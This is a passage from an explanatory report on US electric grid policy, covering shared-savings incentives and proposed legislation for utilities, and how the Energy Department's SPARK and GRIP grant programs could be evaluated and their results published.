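Letting utilities keep part of the savings addresses the profit motive directly. A 2024 bill in Congress, the Advancing GETs Act, would have let a utility keep 10 to 25 percent of the savings for three years if the expected savings were at least four times the cost. Suppose $1 million of sensors saves customers $5 million a year. With a 20 percent share, the utility would earn $1 million a year, more than the $400,000 that shareholders would gain from the second circuit in the earlier example. Customers would keep $12 million of the $15 million saved in the first three years, and all the savings after that.

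The savings are hard to measure because congestion costs also rise and fall with gas prices and the weather. A utility paid a share of the savings has a reason to choose a baseline that exaggerates them, and, as with grants, it might be paid for sensors it would have installed anyway. Federal regulators held a workshop on shared savings in 2021 but have not adopted the idea, and the incentives they were considering in 2026 may take another form.

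Like the long-term planning rule described earlier, the federal Order 2023 changes which options engineers examine. It requires utilities to consider advanced wires, power flow control and switching when they study connections for new power plants. It doesn't require them to consider DLR, and they can still reject the other options.

The REWIRE Act, which focuses on new wires, would speed up environmental review of reconductoring on existing routes and direct federal regulators to improve the return utilities earn on advanced conductors. A higher return could speed up useful projects, but it would also raise their cost to customers and strengthen the preference for capital spending that critics complain about. When Levy and Daly wrote in September 2026, Congress and some states were still trying to push utilities toward these technologies.

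### What would show whether the money mattered

The most convincing test would compare the winners with applicants that narrowly missed out. Suppose that after four years, 18 of 20 winning projects are complete, and so are 12 of 20 that narrowly missed out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the grants would account for about 6 of the 18 completed projects. Comparing completion dates would also show how much time the grants saved.

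The economist Sabrina Howell did this kind of research in a 2017 study, using the department's rankings of small companies that had applied for research grants. She found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. SPARK's rules allow the department to evaluate the program using application information, including confidential material, but they don't appear to require anyone to track what rejected applicants build.

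The department should already have the starting and projected capacity figures from the winners' applications. Under its funding notice, Grid Resilience recipients can spend project money on equipment to measure whether the projected gains occur. The department plans to analyze data from the projects and can withhold further money from a recipient that fails to submit required reports.

The 2021 law also funds formula grants to states and tribes, for which the Department of Energy's *Guidance for Bipartisan Infrastructure Law Grid Resilience Formula Grant Metrics Tracking* (2023) calls for quarterly and annual data. The California Energy Commission's *Annual Project Metrics and Impact Report Instructions* (2024) tell recipients to report data from the five years before a project as well as each year's results. A similar baseline for SPARK could show whether a line's performance changed, but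 not whether the utility would have made the same upgrade without a grant.

Competitive grants can carry similar duties. The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which helps run GRIP, required the City of Lake Worth to submit quarterly written and numerical performance reports for a grid-hardening award, according to NETL's *Federal Assistance Reporting Checklist*. SPARK recipients will probably have similar terms in their agreements, but reports to the department don't automatically become public.

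Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another federal laboratory, has built a database for evaluating the wider GRIP program. Its *Database Development for GRIP Impact Assessments* describes plans to "track, analyze, and share" the results of GRIP projects. Its front page mentions sharing among national laboratories, and it appears to mark the data collection plan for one utility, Allete, as private. Outside researchers may therefore see only the laboratories' conclusions.

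SPARK's notice lets the government publish data first produced under an award but doesn't appear to require it to. Trade secrets and some existing company data would stay confidential. The government could still publish each project's baseline, measured gain, cost and completion date, and when the utility had planned to do the work before it applied.

The department has released more about earlier grants at a similar stage. Its 2024 report to Congress, *Preventing Outages and Enhancing the Resilience of the Electric Grid*, mapped 16 awards from the first GRIP round and gave their dollar amounts, even though the awards still depended on negotiations. Every SPARK applicant had to submit a one-page summary and two slides written for public release. The department could publish those for all 31 projects before construction begins.
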